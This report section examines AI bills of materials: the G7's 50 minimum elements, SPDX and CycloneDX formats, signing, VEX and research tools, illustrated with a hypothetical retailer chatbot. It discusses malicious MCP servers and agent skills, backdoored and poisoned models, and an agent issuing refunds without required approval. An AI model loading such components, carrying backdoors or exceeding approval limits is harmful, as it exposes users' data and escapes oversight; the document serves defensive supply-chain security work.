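The findings about the agents are more informative. Seven of the 13 agents combined considerable autonomy with powerful tools. On a 100-point scale of how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, coding agents averaged only 34.6 and agents that answer from a document store averaged 21.0. The overall risk scores are less dependable. A second formula ranked the agents in a similar order (correlation of 0.73) but gave them the same risk label only 46% of the time.

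AgentRiskBOM would probably not have exposed postmark-mcp. The server had permission to send email before and after the change, so the agent's declared authority stayed the same.

### Checking add-ons against an approved list

Suppose the retailer's chatbot loads only add-ons whose hashes match an approved AIBOM. This rule would have prevented the harm from the Paperclip skills if an engineer had approved them before 11 July, because the altered files would not have matched. It would also have kept a company on postmark-mcp 1.0.15. But the engineer would have had only two days to approve a good version of postmark-mcp, most of the ClawHub skills seem to have been malicious from their first upload, and money-radar would have passed every check.

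Koi warns that developers install MCP servers that appear in no company inventory. Comparing the chatbot's log with the AIBOM might reveal a server that nobody approved before anyone reports it as malicious. A careful reviewer could also have noticed that the Paperclip skills came from "getpaperclipai" instead of "paperclipai". Neither check would expose harmful behaviour in an add-on from an approved publisher.

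The list would have helped most by speeding up the response. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), published on 26 September, identifies 1.0.16 as the version in which postmark-mcp became malicious. A nightly check could have matched that version to the retailer's list, and removing the server would have stopped it from copying more emails. An engineer could also have searched the list for the Paperclip skills, using the names and hashes that Zenity Labs published, and then removed the installed copies, which stayed on users' machines after Vercel took the skills down. The engineer would also have had to replace any passwords and keys the skills could have accessed.

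## The G7's list of what an AI bill of materials should contain

A chatbot can reject an altered add-on only if its AIBOM records information that distinguishes the altered version from the approved one. Designers of AIBOMs have disagreed about what to record. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published the member governments' list, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It contains 50 elements, each one piece of information about an AI system, such as a model's version or a dataset's origin.

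### How the agencies agreed on it

Italy founded the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group in 2024, during its G7 presidency, to bring together the heads of the members' cybersecurity agencies. According to a statement by the group's chairs, the members met in Ottawa on 12 and 13 May 2025 and discussed a "Food for Thought" paper on an "SBOM for AI", the G7's name for an AIBOM. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the result, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, on 12 June 2025. It explained the purpose of an SBOM for AI and outlined some groups of elements, called clusters, but left their contents for later.

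Between August 2025 and February 2026, experts from the agencies decided what each cluster should contain, adding some clusters and dropping others. BSI and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency led the work. The French, Canadian, US, British and Japanese agencies published the result with them, in collaboration with the European Commission.

The working group says that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. But ANSSI, the French agency in the group, congratulated Italy and Germany on adopting the "minimum requirements" in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), published a day later. Voluntary guidance can also become binding in practice when customers write it into contracts or insurers add it to their questionnaires, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026)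 explains.

### Fifty elements in seven clusters

| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when, with which tool and at what stage of development; the author's signature; how components relate |
| System | 9 | The system's name, maker, version and components; where data flows and how the system uses it; the intended application |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifiers, version, maker, hash, design, training method, licence and known limitations |
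| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's name, contents, hash, origin, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to deliver and run the system; a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, the maker's security policy and a link to information on known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests; operating figures such as uptime |
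| Total | 50 | |

Friedman and Leiserson count 48 elements but don't explain how they reached that total. They may have treated a pair such as "hash value" and "hash algorithm" as one element. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), an independent machine-readable version of the list that numbers every element, also has 50.

Much of the list is not specific to AI. All 17 data fields in CISA's general SBOM list of July 2026 have counterparts among the G7's metadata and model elements, often with nearly the same wording. A few of the G7's other 33 elements, such as the system's name and version, would also suit any software.

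### What each cluster would help with

The model elements are most useful for detecting swapped or altered models. The identifier can be a commit hash, such as one that pins a revision on Hugging Face, so these elements can record both the revision and the file hash that a pipeline needs to reject a swapped or altered model.

The working group is less clear about which file the supplier should hash. It defines the hash for an "executable component artifact", a phrase also used in CISA's general list, but model weights are not executable. Its examples are the weights, the model file "or other model related artifacts". A supplier could reasonably hash only the weights. If the model's chat template were in a separate file, an attacker could then change the template and the weights would still match the recorded hash.

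The list also omits the model's file format and the account that uploaded the model, both of which would have helped in earlier cases. No element or example mentions the format, so a company that accepts only safetensors files would have to find it elsewhere. "Model producer" means the organisation that made the model, so an engineer fooled by Open-OSS/privacy-filter would probably have entered "OpenAI". The identifier might still include the account name, depending on which identifier the engineer chose.

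The dataset hash would help with cases like the images behind lapsed web addresses. Provenance covers where the data came from and how the supplier collected, cleaned and labelled it. A provenance entry could help after someone discovers a poisoned source, but only if it is detailed enough. One of the working group's examples of a collection method is "web crawling", which is even vaguer than "Common Crawl".

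The system cluster is the most relevant to agents, although the working group names neither skills nor MCP servers. Under "system data flow", a supplier describes the connections between components and to outside services. For a shop that used postmark-mcp, this entry would have shown that customers' emails passed through the server, but not the hidden copies, because the shop didn't know about them. "System data usage" covers what the system logs and whether the supplier trains models on customers' data. Sakshi Grover of the research firm IDC recommends asking large vendors about this, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026).

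One of the infrastructure cluster's two elements covers libraries, frameworks and runtime environments. Many flaws like those in Starlette and vLLM would fall under this element. It also covers software needed to "deliver" the system, which might include build tools. It is doubtful that LiteLLM would have listed Trivy there, since a pipeline can publish a package without scanning it first.

The most useful addition to the metadata is a second kind of relationship between components. Besides recording that one component includes another, the G7's list lets developers record that one is "largely derived" from another, so SGLang's developers could have recorded that some of their code came from vLLM. CISA similarly recommends treating copied code as a separate version of the original project. Both approaches still depend on developers to record the copying.

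The metadata also includes the author's signature. CISA says that checking whether the list is accurate and complete is a separate task, and that a customer might do it with a tool that analyses the finished program for components missing from the list.

The link to vulnerability information in the security cluster should help a customer learn whether a known flaw is exploitable in this system. VEX has the same purpose. The performance indicators would help less, and would probably have looked normal for Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents.

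### What a customer can check

The elements differ greatly in how far a customer can confirm what the supplier has written:

| Kind of element | Examples | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A tool can fill it in and check it | Version, hash, identifier, timestamp, number of parameters, signature | Compare the entry with the file |
| It rests on the supplier's word | Dataset provenance, training method, the model's lineage (which models it derives from) | Ask for evidence or trust the supplier |
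| It has no agreed vocabulary | Security controls, intended application, data sensitivity, known limitations | Read the entry and interpret it |

By a rough sort, about 30 of the 50 elements belong in the first group, including nearly all the metadata. These overlap most with an ordinary SBOM. The second group contains the information that matters most for poisoned data.

Even a simple element can be hard to check. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet has no weights to hash, and the working group tells an author without access to the file to mark the hash as unknown. Friedman and Leiserson warn that a name alone cannot identify a model, because several models can share it. They add that very large datasets are hard to hash, as are collections such as documents in a shared repository. The retailer's document store is such a collection, and its hash would change whenever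 somebody updated a return policy.

For elements that rest on the supplier's word, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research describes the limit well: "They tell the buyer what the vendor says exists." The supplier may not know either. In SecurityWeek's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*, Nigel Douglas of the software supply-chain company Cloudsmith observes that documentation written afterwards "doesn't reconstruct origin". If nobody recorded who contributed to the public dialogue dataset when its compilers put it together, adding a provenance element in 2026 won't recover the names. (Douglas also credits the G7 with admitting that most of its clusters are difficult to measure consistently, but the guidance contains no such admission.)

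Where there is no agreed vocabulary, two careful people can fill in the same element differently. The working group's examples of "model properties" include the architecture and the number of parameters, while OpenRegTech's definition includes explainability, energy use and the level of autonomy, even though the working group had deliberately not listed autonomy as a separate element.

The two also disagree about "dataset dependency relationship". The working group means the software used to build and maintain a dataset, and any older dataset from which it derives. OpenRegTech means the link between a model and the datasets used to train or test it. The retailer's chatbot contains two models, so after a warning about a dataset, the engineers would need that link to tell which models were affected. Yet none of the G7's ten dataset elements is clearly meant to record it. If two suppliers used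 different definitions, a program that combined their lists could easily mistake a labelling tool for training data.

### Is it really a minimum?

Friedman led much of the US government's work on SBOMs at NTIA and CISA before he joined the Institute for Security and Technology. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, he called the G7 guidance good but probably mislabelled, saying "These aren't the minimum elements."

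In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson argue that elements which are "not mandatory" can hardly serve as a minimum standard. They contrast these with the 2021 SBOM elements, which the Department of Commerce considered necessary for an SBOM to serve its purpose. They expect that without a minimum standard, some companies will invest too little in transparency and others will collect data that does little to reduce risk.

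The main difficulty with the G7's list is probably that it sets no minimum, rather than that it isn't mandatory. CISA's general list creates no new requirements either, but it sets a baseline that an SBOM should meet, and it lets recipients treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. The G7's working group only suggests including its elements, so a supplier could fill in 20 of the 50 and call the result an SBOM for AI, and the customer would have no rule for rejecting it.

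Friedman and Leiserson's complaint about open-ended elements is stronger. They single out "security controls" and "model input-output properties", and say some elements would need considerable standards work before different organisations could fill them in consistently. OpenRegTech's readings support this complaint.

They also criticise the drafting process. The G7's elements came from meetings among the agencies, whereas the 2021 elements came from open discussions among software companies, security researchers and open-source developers, and CISA's general list had a public comment period.

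Outside experts were available to the G7 through the SBOM for AI Tiger Team, whose members came from industry, universities and government. The group began meeting every two weeks in September 2024, and its minutes are collected in *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*. In July 2025, just before the G7's experts started work, the group set out to define the ten most important fields. It planned to work out which fields particular uses of an AIBOM needed, then look for the fields those uses had in common. Friedman and other CISA staff took part, so some of the group's ideas may have reached the G7 informally.

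Choosing items by how they would be used seems a better way to keep a list short. Someone would have to explain, for example, what a customer would do with a dataset's median or skewness, which the G7 gives as examples of "statistical properties".

Two of the group's leaders nevertheless welcomed the G7's list. Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of the security company Cybeats, told CyberScoop that it covered 80 to 90% of what was needed and provided a baseline where there had been none. Daniel Bardenstein, chief executive of Manifest Cyber, called it a strong step but worried about how easily organisations could implement it. Both men have built AIBOM generators, so they benefit commercially from demand for AIBOMs, but they also know from experience how hard the fields are to fill in.

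### A shorter set

Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with 18 "foundational" fields, nine for each dataset and nine for each model. They chose fields that they thought suppliers could obtain today, that would help manage risk, and that different organisations could fill in consistently.

| | For each dataset | For each model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version or date, location | Name, version, identifiers |
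| Integrity | A hash or equivalent | A hash or equivalent |
| Use | Sensitivity, licence | Licence |
| Origin | Supplier, creator, supporting documents | Supplier, original maker, lineage, supporting documents |

The 18 fields are in addition to a full SBOM, which would include the software that connects an agent to its tools. Friedman and Leiserson want the fields to work in both common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX.

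They set aside five further fields as valuable but not yet ready for general use. Four describe a dataset's history: its underlying sources, the datasets it derives from, its country of origin, and how people processed it. The fifth describes a model's role in the system. Country of origin, for example, is hard to specify because a modern dataset often combines material from many countries. Their suggested wording for legislation would still have officials consider the four dataset fields, along with most of the foundational ones.

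The shorter set is better than the longer one in one respect, because it lists a model's supplier, from whom the company obtained it, separately from the organisation that originally made it. If the engineer fooled by the fake privacy tool had recorded it carefully, the entry would have named Open-OSS as the supplier and OpenAI as the maker. That mismatch could have prompted somebody to check whether the account was connected to OpenAI. The same two fields would also show when a stranger had converted and re-uploaded a laboratory's model, which is often harmless but worth knowing.

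The shorter set lacks the G7's elements on training methods, security controls, data flows and performance. These omissions would rarely have mattered in the cases described so far. Where an AIBOM would have helped, it was usually by letting someone look up a name, version, hash or earlier model, all of which the 18 fields and the SBOM cover. Of the omitted elements, the data-flow element is most worth keeping, because it could show which customer information an outside service receives. Neither list has a field for a model's file format.

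### Unknown or withheld?

Friedman and Leiserson propose that suppliers record every missing fact as a "known unknown". Their memo uses the term both for information a supplier doesn't have and for information it chooses to keep secret. They hope that visible gaps and customer pressure will gradually persuade suppliers to disclose more.

Under CISA's July list, SBOM authors should now state whether they don't know a required fact or are withholding it. CISA made this distinction after organisations complained that "known unknowns" was ambiguous. SBOM authors should also have a process for answering questions about security information they have removed.

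If the maker of a commercial model withholds its data sources, the retailer can ask for them in confidence, demand a written assurance, or choose another supplier. If nobody knows where the public dialogue dataset came from, the retailer has nobody to negotiate with, and its engineers have to decide whether to keep using the dataset.

The G7's list has no such general rule. Only four of its elements come with an instruction to mark missing information as unknown: the versions of the SBOM tool, the system and the model, and the model's hash. A blank under "dataset provenance" could therefore mean that the supplier doesn't know the provenance, is withholding it or forgot to fill in the field. But the G7's elements supplement the general SBOM list, so a supplier following both could sensibly apply CISA's rule to all 50.

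Marking gaps also prevents false reassurance. CISA wants a company to be able to conclude that a newly reported vulnerability does not affect it if its SBOM does not list the flawed component. That works when the SBOM lists every library, but if a laboratory has withheld its training data, the model may have been trained on a poisoned dataset that the list omits.

### Autonomy and the missing connections

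The working group considered an element describing how far an AI system makes its own decisions. It accepted that this information could help people judge how much damage a compromise might do, particularly as agents become more common.

The group left the element out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. This is a reason to let each country define autonomy, but the information would still help a company decide which of its systems to check first. A supplier could describe approval steps under "security controls", which includes access controls and administrative measures, but customers could not count on finding them there.

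Raidman's main criticism was that the guidance does not adequately cover what happens while a system is running. The data-flow element lets a supplier describe expected connections but does not record which skill an agent loaded at a given time or how an outside server responded.

The working group also concedes that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security along the supply chain. It wants companies to connect the list to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. ANSSI sets the same condition and says the main benefit is a faster response to vulnerabilities and breaches.

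These connections already exist for libraries, as in the nightly check against OSV, but the 23 model and dataset elements have much less to connect to because they lack a catalogue like CVE. After Düzgün's discovery in November, a company whose AIBOM included the malicious models' hashes would probably still have needed someone to read the news and start the search by hand.

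## Producing, signing and using an AI bill of materials

A program can search thousands of AIBOMs for a bad model's hash only if they all store the hash in the same place and format. The G7's elements cover what to record, and a file format defines how to record it. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, started with ordinary software and now also cover models and datasets.

### How SPDX and CycloneDX describe a model

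SPDX is a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Rajbahadur and colleagues write that organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and for use in build pipelines.

An SPDX 3 file describes items, such as models, datasets, libraries and organisations, and the labelled relationships between them. One label means "trained on", so the file can show which of the retailer's two models was trained on the public dialogue dataset. None of the G7's dataset elements clearly records this relationship.

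SPDX groups its specialised fields into profiles. In the draft standard from ISO (2026), the AI profile has 20 fields, including training information, known limitations and energy use, and the dataset profile has 13. One AI field describes autonomy, which the G7 left out.

SPDX still emphasises licensing. SPDX's *AI* and *Dataset* require every model and dataset to have exactly one "declared" licence, which the maker states, and exactly one "concluded" licence, which the author of the list decides on after looking into it. Few other fields separate a supplier's claim from a customer's judgement this clearly. For example, if the compilers of a dataset declare an open licence for conversations they copied from a private forum, a careful engineer might conclude something different.

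CycloneDX treats a model as a component with an attached model card, which describes the model's design, training data, test results and limits. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends identifying a Hugging Face model by its account, name and revision. An engineer who recorded the fake OpenAI privacy tool this way would have included the account name, "Open-OSS", in the identifier. The supplier field would have helped less, because the guide's example lists "Hugging Face" as the supplier of Alibaba's Qwen-7B. An engineer following that example might have entered "Hugging Face" as the supplier and "OpenAI" as the maker without noticing a problem.

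The guide also shows how to give every file in a model's repository its own entry in the bill of materials, which would then show whether the weights are in safetensors files and whether the model comes with Python code.

For a model derived from other models, the CycloneDX "pedigree" field lists its ancestors and, if known, its descendants. One example in the guide names Meta's Llama 3.2 as the ancestor of a fine-tuned model but gives no revision, so a reader cannot tell which version the developers started from. Another gives Qwen-7B's training approach as "supervised", which means learning from labelled examples. "Self-supervised" fits the guide's definitions better, because the model learned mainly from unlabelled web text, books and code. Suppliers in a hurry will probably make more mistakes than the people who maintain the format.

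Both formats are still changing:

| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| First version with AI fields | 3.0 (April 2024) | 1.5 (June 2023) |
| Final version as of September 2026 | 3.0.1 (December 2024) | 1.7 (October 2025) |
| Formal standard | ISO draft of 3.0, to replace a 2021 standard based on version 2.2.1 | ECMA-424, second edition (December 2025) |
| Next version | 3.1, first test version in January 2026 | 2.0, announced for autumn 2026 |

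*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists 76 relationship types, up from 59, and new profiles for hardware, online services and safety. SPDX (2026) warned that features in the 3.1 test version might still change, and its *News & Announcements* listed no final release by 9 September. A company that adopts the test version now may have to convert its bills of materials later.

CycloneDX 2.0 is the bigger change for agents. OWASP plans separate records of what an agent may do and what it actually does, including which tools it may call and where a person must approve its actions. These records would cover much of what Dutta and Moharir proposed in AgentRiskBOM. For example, a retailer could compare the two records and find that a chatbot had issued refunds without the required approval.

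### Building and testing the SPDX profiles

The SPDX working group on AI began in 2021, and anyone could join its weekly online meetings. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in its 82 meetings, though only 20 had attended more than six. The group considered 103 candidate fields, some from existing documents such as model cards, and kept 36. For the required fields, it chose information that real projects were likely to have, and it postponed more ambitious fields.

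(Rajbahadur and colleagues count 20 AI fields and 18 dataset fields, which makes 38 instead of 36. Their dataset count is also higher than the 13 in the ISO draft, perhaps because it includes some general SPDX fields.)

The group published two drafts for comment from May 2023 and accepted 16 of the 20 changes that people proposed to the AI parts. Rajbahadur and colleagues then tested the result in four main ways:

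| Test | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the EU's AI Act requires for registering high-risk systems | The format could hold 13 of 14 items | It had no way to record who took part in testing |
| Requirements taken from eight earlier studies | It could hold all 46 | Reviewers from two working groups wanted more time for a line-by-line check |
| Interviews with ten practitioners | It covered everything they asked for except configuration and deployment | The researchers recruited them through their own networks |
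| A four-month study at a multinational company | It could supply every field in the company's ethics and legal checklists, and 60% of the fields in its model cards | One company |

The interviews are better evidence than their number suggests, because the researchers did not show interviewees the proposed fields, so nobody could simply agree with a ready-made list.

Still, most of these tests measured whether the format has a field for a fact, and providing a field is easier than finding the fact. Rajbahadur and colleagues concede that the format's good match with medical device rules depends partly on free-text fields, which can hold almost any text and which a program can't easily check.

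In the company study, researchers tried to generate AIBOMs for other organisations' models. They could fill 40% of the fields automatically from web pages and services such as Hugging Face's. People would have to find the other 60% or mark it as unknown.

### An AIBOM for the support chatbot

Suppose the retailer's engineers write an AIBOM for their chatbot on 12 May 2026. A real one would be a long file for programs to read. This is a shorter version for people, with invented models, datasets and values:

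| Part | Known (the engineers checked it) | Claimed (a supplier's word) | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support model 3 | Hash 9e41…; the shop fine-tuned it from Heron-8B on the two datasets below | – | – |
| Heron-8B, the base model | Revision 5b70…; a hash for every file; safetensors, no custom code | Heron Lab trained it on "filtered public web text" | Which web pages |
| Wren-Embed, the matching model | Revision c2d8…; a hash for every file | Wren AI made it | Its training data and any ancestors |
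| Old support chats | 48,200 chats from the shop's records; hash | – | – |
| HelpTalk 3, the public dialogue dataset | 112,000 conversations; hash | Open licence | Who compiled it, and from what |
| Document store | 1,900 documents, with a hash for each | The appliance makers wrote the manuals | – |
| LiteLLM 1.83.7, the gateway | Version and hash | – | – |
| Starlette 0.50.0, which LiteLLM needs | Version and hash | – | – |
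| 214 other libraries and the serving software | Name, version and hash of each | – | – |
| Order look-up, an MCP server on another company's computers | Name and address | Version 2.1; it keeps no customer data | The code it is running |

**Does it contain a library version just reported as malicious?** On 11 May, attackers published a malicious version, 2.4.6, of Mistral's Python package, mistralai. The next day, the engineers search all the library entries and find no mistralai. This rules out the package only if the list includes every library. CycloneDX lets authors mark a set of parts as "complete". If the author is right, a reader can take a missing entry to mean that the library is absent.

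LiteLLM answered the same question for its own software that May, writing that it does not "install or import" the package. A customer with a complete SBOM could check whether LiteLLM installs the package, but would have to read the code or trust LiteLLM's statement that it never imports it.

LiteLLM warned that customers might have installed mistralai separately, in the same environment, for their own applications. Only the customer's list would show that. The search has to use the package's exact name, "mistralai", because searching for "Mistral" could cause a false alarm at any company that uses Mistral's models through LiteLLM.

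**Which products descend from a withdrawn base model?** Suppose Heron Lab finds a backdoor in Heron-8B and withdraws it. The table shows that support model 3 is affected. The retailer also has a program that summarises product reviews using Plover-3B, which another company made by removing the less important weights from Heron-8B. If the summariser's AIBOM mentions only Plover-3B, a search for "Heron" will miss it. So will a search for Heron-8B's hash, because Plover-3B is a different file with a different hash.

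To find the summariser, a program has to follow the lineage from Plover-3B back to Heron-8B. CycloneDX allows this because each ancestor can have its own AIBOM, which the program looks up by identifier. A single missing AIBOM can stop the program from tracing the rest of the lineage, and Ma and colleagues found a chain of fine-tuning 40 steps long. Heron Lab could help by publishing a list of the descendants it knows about, though it would probably know of few.

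**Which parts have no known origin?** The last column shows this. HelpTalk 3 is the most worrying entry because the engineers know neither who compiled it nor where the conversations came from. They could fine-tune again without it. They can do much less about Heron-8B's web pages, since another base model would probably have the same gap. The MCP server's operator, by contrast, knows exactly what code it runs, so the retailer could ask.

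The "known" column takes the most work to keep free of unverified entries. If the engineers copy a hash from the model's web page without computing it themselves, the entry belongs under "claimed".

### What hashes, signatures and build records prove

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a loading program on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Before loading each weight file, the program compared the file's hash with a recorded one. When the researchers changed a single byte in one file, the hashes no longer matched and the program rejected the file. It also rejected a file in a format that can run code.

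A signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. Traditionally, the signer has to guard a private key for years. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids this. The signer logs in with an existing account, or the build pipeline presents its own identity, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts for minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log that is very hard to alter unnoticed. A laboratory can watch the log for signatures made in its name by somebody else, which it could not do if someone stole a traditional signing key.

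A model usually consists of weights, settings, a chat template and sometimes code, so its signature has to cover several files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation group, has a model-signing specification for this. The signing tool computes a hash for each file, collects the hashes in one list and signs the list. If someone then changes only the chat template, verification fails.

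Build provenance is a record, normally written by the build system, of which source code and instructions produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far to trust such a record. At the first level, the record exists. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps and keeps separate builds from affecting each other, so a malicious script can't easily forge the record.

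| Record | What a successful check proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This is the file that somebody listed | The listed file may have been harmful from the start |
| Signature | Someone using the signer's key or account approved the file | That person may be an intruder, as when LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0 in October 2026 |
| Build provenance | A particular build system made the file from particular source code | It may be the wrong source code |
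| Signed AIBOM | A known author wrote the list, and nobody has changed it since | The author may be mistaken or lying |

Each check also needs an expected value to compare against. For example, a customer can detect a wrong repository in a provenance record only if the customer, or the customer's software, already has the name of the right one.

A customer can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source and seeing whether the result is identical. This is rarely practical for a large model, because training it again could cost millions of pounds and small differences between runs would probably produce different weights. The customer therefore depends more on records made during the original training.

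### Tying a model to its training data

Safronov and colleagues designed TAIBOM to carry signatures all the way from the data to the running system. For the retailer it would work roughly like this:

1. The engineers hash and sign the old support chats and HelpTalk 3, then sign a record that groups them as one training set.
2. They sign the training code along with its SBOM, which links to any known vulnerabilities.
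3. After training, they sign the new weights and a settings file that ties those weights to the training set.
4. They sign the software that will run the model, and a record of the finished chatbot points back to everything before it.

If someone swaps the weights or edits the dataset afterwards, its hash no longer matches. If a vulnerability is found in the training code, a program can also follow the links to find which models that code produced. An SBOM of the finished chatbot might not list the training code.

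TAIBOM, which Safronov and colleagues present as a way to detect data poisoning, can detect only poisoning that happens after the signing. If HelpTalk 3 was already poisoned when it was signed, the records would only help the retailer find the models to retrain.

The TAIBOM paper also compares TAIBOM with SPDX and CycloneDX, somewhat unfairly to SPDX. It says SPDX treats datasets as generic files or packages, with no fields designed for data, but SPDX 3.0 had already introduced a dataset profile in 2024, with fields for how data was collected, processed and updated. TAIBOM's real advantage is that it requires signed links between the parts, whereas an SPDX author can state that a model came from a dataset without proof.

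TAIBOM's links don't prevent the engineers from training on a third dataset and leaving it out of the signed record. AIBoMGen, another research system, addresses this by producing the signed AIBOM during training. Dutta and Moharir report that it captures the datasets, the model's details, the computing environment and evidence that nothing has changed. Because the training platform itself records the datasets, a developer should find it harder to leave one out, as long as customers can trust the platform. Neither system can reconstruct a record for a model already trained without one.

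### Cutting false alarms with VEX

Even a perfect list produces many alerts that don't matter. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in an SBOM's components are not exploitable in the product. If that is right, only about ten of every 200 alerts would point to exploitable vulnerabilities.

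A supplier can spare its customers much of this work with a VEX statement, which gives a product's status for one vulnerability. SPDX supports four statuses:

- **Affected:** customers need to do something, such as update.
- **Fixed:** this version contains a repair.
- **Not affected:** the flaw can't cause harm in this product, for a stated reason.
- **Under investigation:** the supplier doesn't know yet.

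The Starlette flaw of May 2026 matches an entry in the retailer's list because the chatbot contains version 0.50.0. A supplier whose product includes the same version but never uses the reported address for access checks could mark the product "not affected", and its customers could ignore the alert. LiteLLM's proxy was affected, so the retailer would need the update. Debian's repaired copies would be marked "fixed".

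A mistaken "not affected" in a VEX statement is worse than no statement because it gives engineers a reason to stop looking. A status that is correct for the product may still be wrong for a customer's set-up, since the supplier doesn't know whether the retailer has put its gateway on the open internet. The OWASP CycloneDX project wants version 2.0 to include the evidence behind each status, such as a test showing that attackers can't reach the flawed code. If an independent researcher disagrees with the supplier, the same file can include both opinions under their authors' names.

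VEX also requires a vulnerability to have an identifier, so it works for those in Starlette and LiteLLM but would do little about a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model that has no CVE.

Radanliev and colleagues tried to automate the judgement of which vulnerabilities are exploitable. Their program combined a system's SBOM and AIBOM with records of what the system did while running, so it could take into account, for example, that an agent never loaded a vulnerable library. They tested it on about 10,000 component entries in synthetic agent systems of 50 to 5,000 components each.

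The program cut false alarms by up to 42% compared with simply matching lists against CVEs. Its precision was 0.96 and its recall 0.92. The AI parts of the list changed the verdict in 31% of the cases that involved them, which suggests that an ordinary SBOM would have been misleading fairly often.

A recall of 0.92 means that the program missed about eight of every hundred exploitable vulnerabilities. That may be acceptable for an overworked team, but not for a gateway that holds all the company's keys. The researchers regard the results as evidence that the method is feasible and do not claim the same accuracy on real systems. An agent might also later load a library that it did not use during the test.

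### How well the tools work

Problems with ordinary SBOMs give reason for caution about AIBOMs. Radanliev and colleagues cite a review of 50 SBOMs for open-source software, none of which met the US government's minimum elements. Two fifths lacked version information, which is needed to tell whether software includes a malicious release. Nearly four fifths lacked licence information. Different tools can also produce different lists for the same software because they work out dependencies differently.

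In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could write an AIBOM with little human help. They built their tool for secure research environments, where scientists analyse sensitive data such as medical records. The tool examines the model before it loads, while it runs and afterwards, looks up the libraries in vulnerability databases, and uses hashes to tie the AIBOM to the results.

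One study compared manual notes, an ordinary SBOM and an automated AIBOM as ways of keeping records for a program that predicts cancer outcomes, which was run in a simulated environment. The study reports 98.7% reproducibility, 96.2% precision in matching vulnerabilities and 63% less manual oversight.

These figures are good, but the test was narrow. Its main example was a single workflow whose model was a set of decision trees, which is far simpler than a language model derived from a long series of earlier models and trained on data from the open web. High precision means that most of the reported vulnerabilities were real matches, so a tool could score 96.2% and still miss many others. The test does suggest that software can record what runs on a machine quite reliably, which is the easier part of an AIBOM to automate.

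In the first of their pilots, Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory designed a very thorough AIBOM with ten categories, from training data to ethics. They found that many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and that filling in the AIBOM by hand would not work at scale.

In the second pilot, they applied the AIBOM to the laboratory's own AI platform and completed one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. They couldn't answer many of the questions about Llama because Meta had not published the information. The team recommended accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer and recording a source and a level of confidence beside each entry. They also wanted separate questions for the people who train a model and the people who run it. The retailer, for instance, can't describe Heron-8B's training but knows which serving software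 it uses.

The team also concluded that a list of components cannot show how those components interact to create a vulnerability. For example, the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws were more dangerous together than apart.

For the third pilot they therefore built the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which tests a model and attaches the results to its record. The framework has 41 fields in five categories, and each field addresses a known kind of attack. The test on GPT-OSS-20B, in which the program refused the altered file, was part of this pilot. The program also looked for signs of poisoning and of test questions in the training data by measuring how well the model predicted particular texts. The team treats these results as reasons to investigate further and does not certify models based on them.

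AIRS has 41 fields, but its demonstration used only one model and two deliberately bad files. This shows that the checks can work but gives no error rate. AIRS also covers only the model, so it would have missed LiteLLM, the malicious skills and postmark-mcp.

Nathanson and colleagues found that SPDX 3.0 matched AIRS well on a model's identity and test results, and that CycloneDX 1.6 overlapped very little with AIRS. Their finding about CycloneDX seems too harsh, because the format had supported machine-learning models since version 1.5. They argue more convincingly that neither format had a proper place for security evidence, such as a log showing that a program had rejected an unsafe file.

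### How many organisations use AIBOMs

The number of organisations that produce AIBOMs is much harder to determine than the number of tools. OWASP CycloneDX says more than 300 tools work with its format, across more than 20 programming languages. That figure mostly reflects interest in SBOMs, and a tool may be able to read a model's entry even if none of its users has ever written one.

Large projects have adopted ordinary SBOMs. The Python Software Foundation, for example, has published an SPDX SBOM with official Python downloads since version 3.14, released in October 2025. The AIBOM examples are smaller. Rajbahadur and colleagues studied one multinational company, and Nathanson and colleagues worked with their own laboratory's platform.

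The ten practitioners whom Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed in 2022 and 2023 described their methods of tracing AI systems as improvised and inadequate. An engineer at a start-up said that documentation was usually a low priority there, but that explaining things later took a lot of the engineer's time anyway. Automatic tools would help with documentation, though mainly for facts that a program can find.

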